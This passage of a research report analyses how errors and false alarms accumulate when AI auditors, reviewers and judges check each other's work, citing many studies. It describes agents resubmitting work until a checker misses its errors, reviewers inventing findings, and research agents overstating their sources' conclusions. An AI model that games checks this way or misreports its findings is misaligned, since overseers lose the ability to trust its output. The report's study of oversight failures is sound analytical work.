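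Assuming constant rates is often too optimistic, because the errors left after one check tend to be those that the checker finds hard to detect. Suppose the auditor in the example can detect only 12 of the 20 errors. After the first round, 19 errors remain: 3 that it caught but the author agent failed to repair, 8 that it can't detect, and 8 introduced by changes it requested. If it objects only to the first 3, its recall drops from 60% to 16%, although the auditor hasn't changed. With *d* at 0.2 and the other rates as before, a second round repairs about 3 errors and creates about 8, raising the total from 19 to 24.

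This second round assumes that the auditor wrongly flags some of the 72 sound claims it had already passed. If it repeated its earlier verdicts exactly, the round would do little good or harm. The danger is greatest when the auditor misses the same errors each time but raises false alarms at random.

The remaining errors can also be inherently harder. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, in the set-up of a problem or its logic, which they struggle to correct without outside help. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of a stronger DeepSeek model's. The DeepSeek model gained little after its first round of reflection, while GPT-3.5 kept improving through the third. These are old models on simple problems, but if the pattern holds, a good author agent leaves its reviewers fewer but harder errors.

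### How much damage does a false alarm do?

The example's result is very sensitive to *h*. *h* is low if the author agent checks each complaint and rejects the baseless ones, and high if it complies with all of them.

| Chance that a false alarm spoils a sound claim (*h*) | Errors after round one | Errors after round two, with *d* = 0.2 | Long-run share if *d* stays at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 24 | 18% |
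| 0.5 | 15 | 17 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 13 | 13 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 12 | 11 | 2% |
| 0 | 11 | 9 | 0% |

An experiment on computer code gives a rough idea of a realistic value for *h*. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) simulated a false alarm with convincing evidence by giving a model correct programs along with a failure report from an earlier, faulty version. The model was free to return each program unchanged, but it broke 34 of 135, or 25%. When the report described the current program, the model broke 4 of 135. At *h* = 0.25, the first round in the table is clearly worthwhile and the second achieves nothing. Research claims may behave differently because a sentence, unlike a program, can't be run again to check whether it still works.

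Only the product of *f* and *h* enters the formula, so halving the reviewer's rate of false alarms does as much good as halving how often the author gives in to them. An *f* of 10% is probably far too high for the best current reviewers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.5 raised 131 flags on 15 machine-learning papers without planted errors, and a panel judged 12 of the flags clearly false, or 0.8 per paper. If each paper contained about 100 claims, nearly all of them sound, *f* would be a little under 1%. With *f* at 1% and *h* back at 1, the first round reduces the example's errors from 20 to about 12, and the break-even point drops to roughly 2%.

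Published error rates can't go directly into the formula, though. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* defines a reviewer's false-positive rate as the share of its flags that are false, while *f* is the share of sound claims that the reviewer flags. The two can move in opposite directions. When GPT-5.5 received a more structured prompt, it raised 9 false flags instead of 12, but only 69 flags in total, so its published rate rose from 9% to 13%. Rates also differ by kind of claim. In the machine-learning papers, the panel rejected 67% of the leading systems' pooled flags about mathematics, compared with 3% of those about general issues. An author agent therefore takes a much greater risk by accepting every flag about mathematics than by accepting every flag about general issues.

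### Filters, editors and reporters

So far, the author agent has acted as an *editor*, rewriting whatever the auditor flagged. In chains that use the flags in other ways, errors add up differently.

A *filter* only removes claims, so it can't turn a sound claim into a wrong one, and *h* does not apply. At any base rate, the share of wrong claims falls whenever the filter removes them at a higher rate than sound claims (*d* greater than *f*). However, later stages never receive the sound claims it deletes. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) notes that a review pipeline can raise its precision by dropping doubtful findings, and that the published figure won't show how many of those were real. The paper recommends reporting the error rate of the deletions alongside the precision. In its own code-review pipeline, requiring models from different families to agree lowered the error rate but also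 cut the number of findings from 8 to 6.

An editor keeps the content but may damage correct claims. It avoids this risk if it revises only claims that are wrong. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) shows this with small code-writing models. Forced revisions nearly always broke more programs than they fixed, but total successes rose once the system stopped revising programs that already worked. The system could identify those programs by running the code. For most research claims, the editor has only the auditor's opinion about whether the claim is wrong.

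A *reporter* leaves the paper unchanged and adds its findings as new claims. In the running example, it adds 20 accusations, 8 of them false. The reader now has 120 statements, 28 of them wrong, so the share of wrong statements has risen from 20% to 23%. The reader still benefits from warnings on 12 of the paper's 20 errors. But anyone who relies on the report alone, as a meta-reviewer may, sees only the accusations, 40% of which are false.

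The accusations are therefore a good target for the next check. Suppose a second auditor with the same rates examines the 20 accusations. It rejects about 5 of the 8 false ones and 1 of the 12 true ones, so about 80% of its objections are right. If it instead examines the 80 claims that the first auditor passed, only 8 of which are wrong, at most 40% of its objections are right.

### Late checks raise mostly false alarms

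The gap between 80% and 40% comes entirely from the base rate of errors. Each stage that removes errors lowers the base rate for the next stage, which lowers that stage's precision. The table shows four filters in sequence, under the optimistic assumption that each one finds 60% of the errors left by earlier filters and flags 10% of the sound claims.

| Filter | Claims it receives | Share wrong | Errors removed | Sound claims removed | Precision |
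|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| 2 | 80 | 10% | 4.8 | 7.2 | 40% |
| 3 | 68 | 4.7% | 1.9 | 6.5 | 23% |
| 4 | 60 | 2.1% | 0.8 | 5.8 | 12% |

At the end, 53 claims remain and only about 1% of them are wrong, but the filters have deleted 47 claims, more than half of them sound. Seven of every eight claims the last filter deletes are sound, although it is exactly as good as the first at judging claims. An editor in place of the fourth filter would act on the same mostly mistaken complaints and rewrite sound claims. If all four filters miss the same errors, nearly every claim the later ones delete is sound.

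When faulty references are rare, a smaller share of a citation checker's flags are right. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested checkers on references to machine-learning papers, just over half of which contained a deliberate or real error. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 47.6% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 5.0% of the valid ones, so about 92% of its flags were right. The researchers consider 2% a more realistic share of faulty references for a conference. At that rate, about 16% of Gemini's flags would be right, the highest share among the independent language models. For the checkers that flag the most references, fewer than one flag in 35 would be right, even though they catch at least 87% of the faulty references.

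Even with tools to look up each reference in databases, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged between 43% and 48% of the valid references, though they caught nearly all the faulty ones. They tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, and real papers are often missing from at least one database. A two-stage system did much better. A rule-based program first sorted the references into verified, faulty and uncertain, then passed only the uncertain ones to a language model with tools, so the model could not wrongly flag references the program had already verified. With Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, the system caught 99.0% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the valid ones. These figures probably overstate the system's accuracy, because the program was developed alongside the test by the same team, which presents them as an upper bound. Even at these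 rates, if 2% of references were faulty, only about 35% of the system's flags would be correct.

### Trying again until the checker accepts

An author agent can also respond to a rejection by starting over with a new paper, which gives the checker another chance to miss an error. The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the papers a conference had rejected. If it judged each new paper independently, an agent whose papers were no better than those would still get one accepted within three attempts about 89% of the time.

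Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this strategy with programming problems. A model wrote solutions until one passed a short set of tests, and the team then ran a much longer set to check whether the solution worked. They call a wrong program that passes the short tests a "false positive", which is a miss in this report's terms. Weaker models produced such programs more often. This limits how much retrying can help, because more attempts don't make an accepted program more likely to be correct. If a strong model's first attempts are correct more often than a weak model's accepted programs, the weak model can't match it, however much computing power it uses.

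Answers accepted on later attempts are more likely to be wrong, because the problems that still need another attempt are mostly hard. Stroebl and colleagues model this with easy and hard problems, using values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024. Llama writes a correct program 87% of the time on easy problems, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. In this model, 16% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are wrong. This rises to 42% on the second attempt and 58% on the third, although the tests are equally strict each time.

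The best number of attempts depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If it does as much harm as a correct one does good, the model should stop after two attempts, and if it does twice as much harm, after one. In the team's experiments with four models, five attempts or fewer were best when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good. At ten times the harm, nearly every model they considered would do better not to try. The models are old, and newer ones will get more problems right the first time. The ceiling remains wherever a checker accepts some wrong work, though it may be too high to matter. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that misses lower the success rate by at most the number of attempts times the average share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. With five attempts and a checker that accepts 1% of wrong answers, misses therefore lower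 the success rate by at most five percentage points.

A late-stage auditor raises mostly false alarms because errors have become rare. The base rate also affects a checker of new discoveries, which accepts mostly errors when true discoveries become rare. *NOVA* (2026) calls this second problem the "contamination trap". As a research system uses up the findings within its reach, fewer of its candidates are both new and valid, so the checker needs an ever lower miss rate to keep the accepted results mostly true. The system also builds on the results it has accepted, so a wrong one can influence the candidates it produces next.

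### Does the layout of the agents matter?

The chains above run in a line, but many systems have several agents working side by side. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. It used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, such as financial analysis, planning and software repair. In an "independent" team, the agents work alone and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In a "centralised" team, an orchestrator hands out the work and cross-checks the results. Agents in a "decentralised" team debate each other, and "hybrid" teams combine an orchestrator with debate between agents.

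The paper's best-known result is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. These figures come from an analysis of execution records and measure the extra work that arises when agents fail to coordinate, not the number of wrong answers. A single agent already failed 53% of the tasks on average, so a team could not fail 17 times as many. Kim and colleagues put the increase in failed tasks at a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. Going by their average success rates, independent teams failed 63% of the tasks, 1.2 times as many as a single agent, and centralised teams failed 54%, almost the same as a single agent.

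*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites the larger figures, 17.2 and 4.4, as measured values of error amplification, even though it defines error amplification as a ratio of failure probabilities and proves that this ratio can't exceed the number of agents for independent teams. Kim and colleagues have revised their paper since December 2025, so an earlier wording may have contributed to the mix-up. Either way, a chain of human-written papers can turn a measure of wasted effort into a measure of wrong answers as easily as a chain of AI reviewers could.

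The evidence on whether cross-checking helps is mixed. Teams whose agents check each other made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while teams whose agents work independently made 4.6% more. Checking also introduced misread messages and conflicting assignments, which can't occur with a single agent. These affected 1.8% of cases in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which have the most complicated rules. Fewer factual errors also didn't lead to more completed tasks. Centralised teams completed 46.3% of the tasks and single agents 46.6%, partly because all systems had the same budget and the teams used much of theirs on messages.

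The averages hide very large differences between tasks. In financial analysis, where agents could look into revenue, costs and regulation separately, centralised teams raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. In a planning game where each step depends on the one before, they lowered it from 57% to 28%. Error amplification did not significantly predict success once the statistical model included other team features, so the amplification figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are a poor basis for choosing a team layout. None of the tasks was peer review, which involves both kinds of work. Agents can check a paper's citations separately, but not the steps of a proof, which depend on each other.

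A more direct approach is to measure how each agent responds to errors in its input and calculate the effect on the whole system. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) does this with a method named REPA, which captured the relative strength of error propagation across several models and workflows. The equivalent for a chain of reviewers would be to measure *d*, *r*, *f* and *h* at every stage, on the material that stage receives, because a recall of 60% on fresh manuscripts is weak evidence of how well an auditor performs when it works third in line.

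## How can another round of review add false claims?

The formulas above use a fixed false-alarm rate. In practice, the rate depends on the reviewer's instructions, what else the reviewer reads, and how recent its knowledge is. A second round can change all three and so introduce false claims that the first round did not make.

### Pressure to find something

People often check a model's work by asking the same model to review it in the same conversation. Song (2026) suggests in *Cross-Context Review* that this works poorly because the conversation is full of the reasoning that led to the mistakes. The alternative is *fresh-context review*, in which a new session is given the work but not the conversation that produced it.

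To compare the two, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean (ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. One function, for example, counted Saturdays as business days. The same model then reviewed every artifact under four conditions, three times each. The results use the *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

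F1 is high only if both are high. An auditor with 60% on each has an F1 of 0.6.

| Review by Claude Opus 4.6 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, artifact only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 0.286 |
| Same conversation, first review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 0.271 |
| New session, artifact and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 0.238 |
| Same conversation, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 0.217 |

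The only advantage of the artifact-only review that held up was over a second review in the same conversation. The paper's first version also reported that a new session beat a single review in the original conversation. Song withdrew that claim after discovering that 92% of the findings in one run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Without that run, the lead is no longer statistically significant.

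The second review in the same conversation had about as many findings as the first (5.5 per artifact, compared with 5.6) but identified fewer of the planted errors. The instructions may partly explain this. According to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), the prompt for this condition told the model that it might have missed something and asked it to focus on parts it had not mentioned before. A model that followed these instructions would leave out some of the errors it had already reported.

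*More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) tested whether a second round of review helps if every step runs in a new session. A reviewer read the artifact, listed its findings and wrote questions for the author. Another session answered as the author, and then a second reviewer, also in a new session, reviewed the artifact with the questions and answers. In one variant the second reviewer saw only the questions, and in another only the artifact. The table gives averages per artifact, and the two-round rows combine the findings from both rounds.

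| | Planted errors found | False findings | Duplicates | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 | 0.376 |
| Second reviewer sees questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 3.70 | 0.303 |
| Second reviewer sees questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 3.27 | 0.293 |
| Second reviewer sees only the artifact | 3.10 | 9.70 | 5.60 | 0.263 |

The first round produced about two false findings for every planted error it found. The second round, with questions and answers, added nearly nine false findings for every new planted error it found. For half of the artifacts, it found no new planted errors. In one piece of code, the second reviewer reported seven new findings, but only one was real. The others included style suggestions and speculation about performance.

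Song attributes the decline to "false positive pressure". By the second round the easy errors are gone, but the reviewer still has to report something, so it invents findings. This is plausible, but the last row of the table casts doubt on it. The second reviewers in that row saw only the artifact and didn't know it had been reviewed before, so they weren't under pressure to report something new. Yet they added 4.47 false findings per artifact, more than the reviewers who knew about the first round. Song ran this variant only once per artifact, but the difference is large. A simpler explanation that fits all three variants is that each review finds many of the same planted errors and adds false findings of its own, so combining two unfiltered reviews adds mostly false ones.

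The scoring also makes the second round look more harmful than it was. Duplicates lower precision, although they mislead nobody and are easy to merge. Without them, F1 is roughly 0.41 for one round and 0.37 for two, which removes about two fifths of the gap between the rounds. As in the SPOT test, correct findings that were not on the list also count as false. Song checked 20 borderline findings by hand and judged all of them false, but that is a small sample compared with the more than 2,000 findings scored as false.

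The two experiments also gave different results for a single review in a new session. Its F1 was 0.286 in the first experiment and 0.376 in the second, which Song attributes to a better program for matching findings to planted errors. But a better matching program can't explain why these reviews also contained more findings in the second experiment, about 7.9 per artifact after removing duplicates, compared with 4.5 in the first. Both experiments come from one author, who used the same model for writing, planting errors and reviewing.

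Even so, an unfiltered second round is risky if an author agent acts on everything it reports. The round finds 0.37 new errors for every 3.24 new false findings, so by the break-even condition it does harm if more than about one false finding in nine spoils a sound passage. In the code experiment by Gao and colleagues, a convincing false alarm spoiled sound code a quarter of the time. Filtering helped in Song's study, where keeping only findings that at least two of three separate reviews agreed on raised F1 to 0.393, the study's best result.

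Research on code review provides better evidence that instructions alone can produce false findings. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) found that models tended to assume a correct program had defects when they were asked to explain and fix it as well as judge it. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found the same pattern, with many false alarms and comparatively few missed defects. The 2025 paper reduced the problem by having the model list the program's requirements first and then check each one.

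Newer models differ widely in how often they reject correct work. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which twelve current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs. But the share of correct designs they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%, so catching errors does not have to mean raising many false alarms.

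The pressure is also weak in the best current reviewers of research papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, a panel judged the flags that AI systems raised on unaltered papers. In astrophysics, fewer than 9% of flags were clearly false for every system except two built on open-weight models. In machine learning, the rate was below 10% for six of nine systems. The other three, at 11.5% to 22.7%, were single models given a structured prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 with a free-form prompt had a rate of 1.0% in astrophysics. These rates leave out flags the panel found ambiguous, and the test covered only one round of review.

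### Criticising the discussion instead of the work

In a pilot for the multi-round experiment, Song noticed that some second reviewers had stopped reviewing the artifact. In one case, three of four new findings were criticisms of the author session's answers. One was that a suggested fix confused two data types. The criticism was valid, but the fix appeared only in the conversation, so the artifact did not contain the error.

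Song calls this "Review Target Drift". The pilot prompt had encouraged it by asking the reviewer to "also verify whether the author's answers are correct". A new prompt told the reviewer to look for errors in the artifact and not to criticise the conversation, but false findings fell only from 11.4 to 10.5 per artifact. Song concludes that the conversation distracts the model whatever its instructions. Even if that's true, drift can't be the main reason for the extra false findings in the full experiment, because the reviewers who saw no conversation added the most.

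Drift is still a problem in a verification chain, because later stages may not be able to tell whether a complaint is about the paper or about the reply to its reviewers. Authors often reply with rough explanations or quick sketches of a repair, which are more likely to contain errors than the paper. A meta-reviewer who reads "the proposed correction is wrong" in the second round may count it against the paper, even if the original passage never needed correcting. Reviews would avoid this if they listed complaints about the paper separately from complaints about the reply, as Song recommends.

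### Claims that grow in summaries

A true finding can also become false when shortened. According to Song's later paper, the multi-round experiment increased false positives by 62% "without improving recall", but recall in that experiment rose from 0.529 to 0.607. Song used Claude Code to draft and revise parts of the text, so either a person or a model could have made the error.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured how often this happens. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts and articles, and checked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: dropping the limits on who or what the result applies to, moving it from the past tense into the present, and turning a description into a recommendation. One study of patients with severely blocked leg arteries and no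 other surgical options reported that a procedure "was safe and could be performed successfully". DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option".

Peters and Chin-Yee found that, when summarising research, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Summaries by Anthropic's Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the overall odds of a broad conclusion, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with that instruction. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared several models with experts who summarise medical articles for other doctors, and the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries.

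The paper's abstract describes this last result as "nearly five times more likely", which is easy to misread because 4.85 is a ratio of odds. If a quarter of the experts' summaries contained a broad conclusion, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that about 62% of the models' summaries did, or two and a half times as many. Some of the changes counted as broader were also minor, such as changing a study's finding that coffee "did not" increase a type of irregular heartbeat to "does not". The researchers compared each summary only with the original text, so they can't tell whether the evidence would have justified the broader version.

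Models may broaden claims partly because they misread them. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that two leading models may interpret general statements without numbers or qualifiers more broadly than the scientists who wrote them intended. If so, even a careful summary could overstate a result.

Overstatement remains common in current systems. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined research reports by seven systems that search for and combine sources. For each conclusion, a pipeline of language models collected the evidence for and against it from the cited sources and rated on a five-point scale how far the conclusion went beyond that evidence. In reports on one set of 65 research questions, the share of conclusions rated materially overstated ranged from 27% for GPT Sol 5.6 to 93% for Gemini Deep Research, and was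 51% for Claude Opus 5.5. A human annotator agreed with only 62% of these ratings in a sample, so the true shares may be lower.

One overstated conclusion was that a new method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of training a model on data that differ between institutions. According to the sources, the method eases the problem, but it still performs worse as those differences grow.

Many systems barely read the sources they cited. On the same questions, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of the pages in its reference lists and GPT Luna 5.6 only 19%, so they often worked from search snippets that left out the limitations. When the team gave both models the full documents and told them to match their conclusions to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5 and from 29% to 12% for Luna. Providing only the documents or only the instructions helped much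 less.

These studies looked at summaries of research, not summaries of reviews, so it is unknown how often summaries overstate reviewers' complaints in the same way. A summary can, for example, shorten a narrow counterexample to "conjecture refuted". Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, found that the label "unverified" can also disappear when an agent summarises a claim or stores it for the next agent.

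### Unfamiliar things reported as nonexistent

Claude Code's mistaken conclusion that gpt-5 did not exist is an example of a wider problem. Kim and colleagues tested citation checkers and found that models wrongly flagged references far more often when the cited papers were published after the models' training cutoffs. This happened because the models treated unfamiliar papers as suspicious, and they did not seem to account for the limits of their own knowledge.

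A later training cutoff reduces these false flags but does not eliminate them. GPT-5.4's training data extend to August 2025, yet it wrongly flagged 41.3% of the valid references to papers from 2024 and 2025. That rate was well below those of the earlier-cutoff models that flagged the most valid references, but far above those of the models with the latest cutoffs. A model can fail to recognise an obscure paper even if the paper came out before the model's cutoff.

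A second round of review by a different model can introduce errors that the first reviewer would not have made. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song had GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models review artifacts that Claude had written. The reviewers produced 1,995 false findings, and Song used a keyword search to classify 187 of them as products of the reviewer's own training data, but did not check the classification by hand. Of those 187, 136 described a real feature or tool as nonexistent, which is about 7% of all the false findings. The severity labels would not have helped a reader much, since the reviewers called more than half of their false findings major or critical.

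In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test for nonexistence. Their experiment needed claims that were certainly false, including some about things that do not exist. They accepted a claim of that kind as false only if an authoritative source contradicted it or the thing was missing from an official record that should have been complete, and they did not count an unsuccessful web search as enough evidence.

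### When another round helps

A further round is more useful when it brings in evidence or a task that the earlier rounds lacked. A first review of the *Cross-Context Review* draft, done in a new session, found 15 errors, including numbers in the abstract that did not match the tables. A later session focused on the references and found ten more problems. Seven of the paper's 15 references had invented or wrong author names. Song notes that the first reviewer had checked the numbers, logic and structure, but not whether the cited authors were real. Even after both reviews, the published paper attributed two percentages to a source that does not contain them, which Song corrected in the second version.

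Singha Roy and colleagues tested the value of outside evidence more systematically. They had Luna and Sonnet 5 revise their own research reports without searching the web, and GPT-5 scored the reports against the benchmark's criteria. Luna's first drafts scored 68.3 and Sonnet 5's scored 64.4.

| What the model received for the revision | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | +0.4 | +1.1 |
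| Full text of the cited documents | +4.1 | +9.7 |
| Extracted evidence for and against its conclusions | +4.4 | +12.0 |

Another round brought almost no improvement without new material, but both models improved substantially when given extracted evidence, even though it was only a tenth to a fifth as long as the documents. But the scores mainly reward reports for covering what experts expect, and the revised reports were two to three times as long as the drafts. They may have scored higher because they included more, while also adding new errors.

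Other kinds of outside feedback can work too. Song cites 2024 research by Gou and colleagues in which models corrected themselves by using calculators and running code. The answers in the multi-round experiment were weaker feedback because they came from another session of the same model, which had only the artifact and the questions.

The best test of a full round of checking is an experiment by Zhu and colleagues with research agents that had read false information. For each of 100 research questions, the team invented a false conclusion and wrote convincing documents to support it. One conclusion, which included invented accuracy figures, was that a chemistry program had a new command for a difficult modelling problem. The team then added the documents to the agents' search results. None of the open-source agents reached the false conclusions without these documents, but they did so in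 54.7% of reports on average when given just one.

Another agent then revised the finished reports. It searched for evidence on each claim that mattered to the conclusion, kept supported claims, corrected contradicted ones, and qualified or removed those it could not settle. When one research system ran on three different models, this revision lowered the share of reports with the false conclusion from 60–76% to 20–58%.

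The refining agent was limited mainly because it searched the same sources as the original agent, including the false documents, and so could find "confirmation" for the claim it was supposed to check. Without a second agent, a warning before the research began to treat information as unverified reduced the share of reports containing the false conclusion to between 37% and 57%. Combining the warning with refinement worked best for two of the models. For the third, Intern-S1-Pro, 62% of reports still contained the false conclusion under the combination, compared with 57% after the warning alone and 58% after refinement alone.

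The false documents also misled agents more often when they arrived late. When they appeared in the first search, 40.5% of reports adopted the false conclusion, compared with 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. Continuing their research apparently gave the agents a chance to find better sources or drop the false ones, which is the opposite of errors accumulating from step to step.

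Zhu and colleagues counted only whether a report adopted the planted conclusion, not how many correct claims the refining agent weakened, deleted or wrongly changed. Their results therefore show how many errors another round can remove, but not how many it adds.

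## Do several AI judges catch what one misses?

It costs little to have a different model check a review, and a panel of several models costs little more. Whether the panel catches an error that one judge missed depends on why the judge missed it. Another judge will often notice an error that the first overlooked by chance. But if the first judge passed the error because of a gap in its training data or a general reluctance to object, other models with the same gap or reluctance will pass it too.

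### Why a single judge passes wrong work

An *LLM-as-judge* is a language model that grades another model's output or decides whether to accept it. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured how well 14 such judges recognise wrong work. The models first wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, for example by pointing to a wrong line and suggesting a fix. Each model then judged all the feedback, including its own, as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid, because it gave wrong advice or referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

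Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, a pattern Jain and colleagues call "agreeableness bias". Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, at 53.5%, but it also rejected about 16% of the valid feedback, more than any other judge. A judge that accepted everything would have been right about 92.5% of the time, so a judge can have high overall accuracy and still miss most of the invalid feedback.

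One explanation is that the judge makes the same mistake as the model it is judging. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by using one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for other models. Whenever both models had picked the same wrong option, the key marked it as correct. The judges therefore overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. They also underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks right answers as wrong on any question it got wrong.

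A judge that already has the right answer does much better. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten recent models 600 difficult questions, each with Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer and the verified answer. The judges' verdicts were right 96.5% of the time on average. This figure may be slightly too high, because for 553 of the questions the team counted a verdict as correct if at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed on it, even though nearly all of them could have made the same mistake. Judges with similar accuracy made different kinds of errors. The share of errors that were wrongful acceptances differed by up to 56 percentage points between models.

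Checking an answer against a known solution is easier than checking a new research claim, for which no verified answer exists. The feedback experiment is closer to checking a new claim, though its models are now old.

### Majority, veto and correction

Jain and colleagues also tested ways to combine the 14 verdicts to estimate, without human labels, what share of a model's feedback was valid. For one model, Qwen Coder Plus, the true share was 92.8%, but the judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%. The table shows each method's largest error.

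| Method | Largest error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote, with verdicts missing | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, after repairing the data | 4.8 |
| Veto by any four judges, after repairing the data | 2.8 |
| Regression, no labelled data | 15.8 |
| Regression, labelled feedback from five models | 1.2 |

Nearly 10% of the verdicts were missing at first, mostly because judges had not followed the required output format. Under the majority rule, feedback needed eight "valid" votes out of 14, so a missing vote had the same effect as an objection. The veto rule rejects feedback only when at least four judges object, so missing votes barely affect it.

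The veto also caught more of the invalid feedback than the majority vote did, 30.9% compared with 19.2%, but it still missed most of it. Out of 1,000 pieces of feedback, about 75 would be invalid, and the veto would catch 23 of them. It would also reject about 42 of the 925 valid pieces, so only about a third of its rejections would be correct. The share of invalid feedback among the accepted pieces would fall from 7.5% to about 5.5%. The team needed the human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

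The regression corrects for each judge's known habits. In the notation used earlier, *e* is the share of wrong claims, *d* the share of those that a judge catches and *f* the share of sound claims that it wrongly flags. The judge then accepts a share

*a* = (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *e*(1 − *d*)

of all claims, and solving for *e* gives

*e* = (1 − *f* − *a*) / (*d* − *f*).

Suppose a judge catches 25% of wrong claims (*d*), flags 3% of sound ones (*f*) and accepts 95% of all claims. It rejects only 5%, but the formula estimates that 9% are wrong. If *f* is really 2%, the estimate rises to about 13%. Because the result is so sensitive to these rates, the method performs badly without labelled data to measure them. Jain and colleagues estimated the rates for all the judges at once, and matched the veto with labels for just one model's feedback.

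The regression's lead over the veto may be smaller than the table suggests, because the regression's 1.2 is an average over tests on one remaining model at a time, while the veto's 2.8 is the largest error across all six models. More importantly for a verification chain, the regression estimates only how many claims are wrong, not which ones. A conference could use it to monitor the quality of its submissions, but an author agent couldn't use it to decide what to rewrite.

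No voting rule can catch an error that every judge accepts. All 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback. If each judge had independently caught 20% of the invalid feedback, only about 4% would have been missed by all 14.

### AI-polished papers and unstable scores

A judge's verdict can depend on things unrelated to whether the claims are right. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite papers using their source text and AI reviews of them. AI reviewers then scored the new versions 0.45 points higher on average. Baumann and colleagues call this "paper laundering" and attribute the gain to style. The rewriting model had read the reviews, so it may also have responded to particular complaints, but it ran no new experiments. If all the judges on a panel give AI-polished prose higher scores, averaging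 those scores won't remove the advantage.

A single model can also give the same paper different scores. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes a University of Auckland study in which Zongrui Yang's team collected nearly 14,000 AI reviews of 200 papers from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Each model reviewed each paper ten times under identical conditions. The steadiest model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. Voss's headline mistakenly presents that figure as the share of papers whose scores drifted.

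Ten identical scores is a demanding test, because a reviewer that gave its usual score about 94% of the time would pass it for only a little over half of the papers. Depending on the model, all ten scores stayed within one point for 91.5% to 100% of the papers. Human reviewers disagree far more. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) found that across 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027, one reviewer's rating had a rank correlation of only 0.20 with the average of the other two. *APRES* (2026) likewise found committees of AI reviewers more consistent than human ones.

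A judge that gives the same grade every time can still be wrong or harsh. *Into the Unknown* (2026) used AI judges to grade AI agents' work on open research problems. GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of submissions the same overall grade in all four runs, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. But GPT-6 Astra was perfectly consistent in deciding whether submissions met both of the first two requirements only because it always decided that they didn't.

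Switching model versions changes verdicts much more than rerunning the same version. Guo had twenty models review submissions to ICLR 2027 before the conference made its decisions. On 183 randomly chosen papers, the share that received an accepting score was 52 percentage points lower with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 4.6, released seven months earlier. When each version reviewed a smaller sample of papers a second time, only one paper switched between acceptance and rejection.

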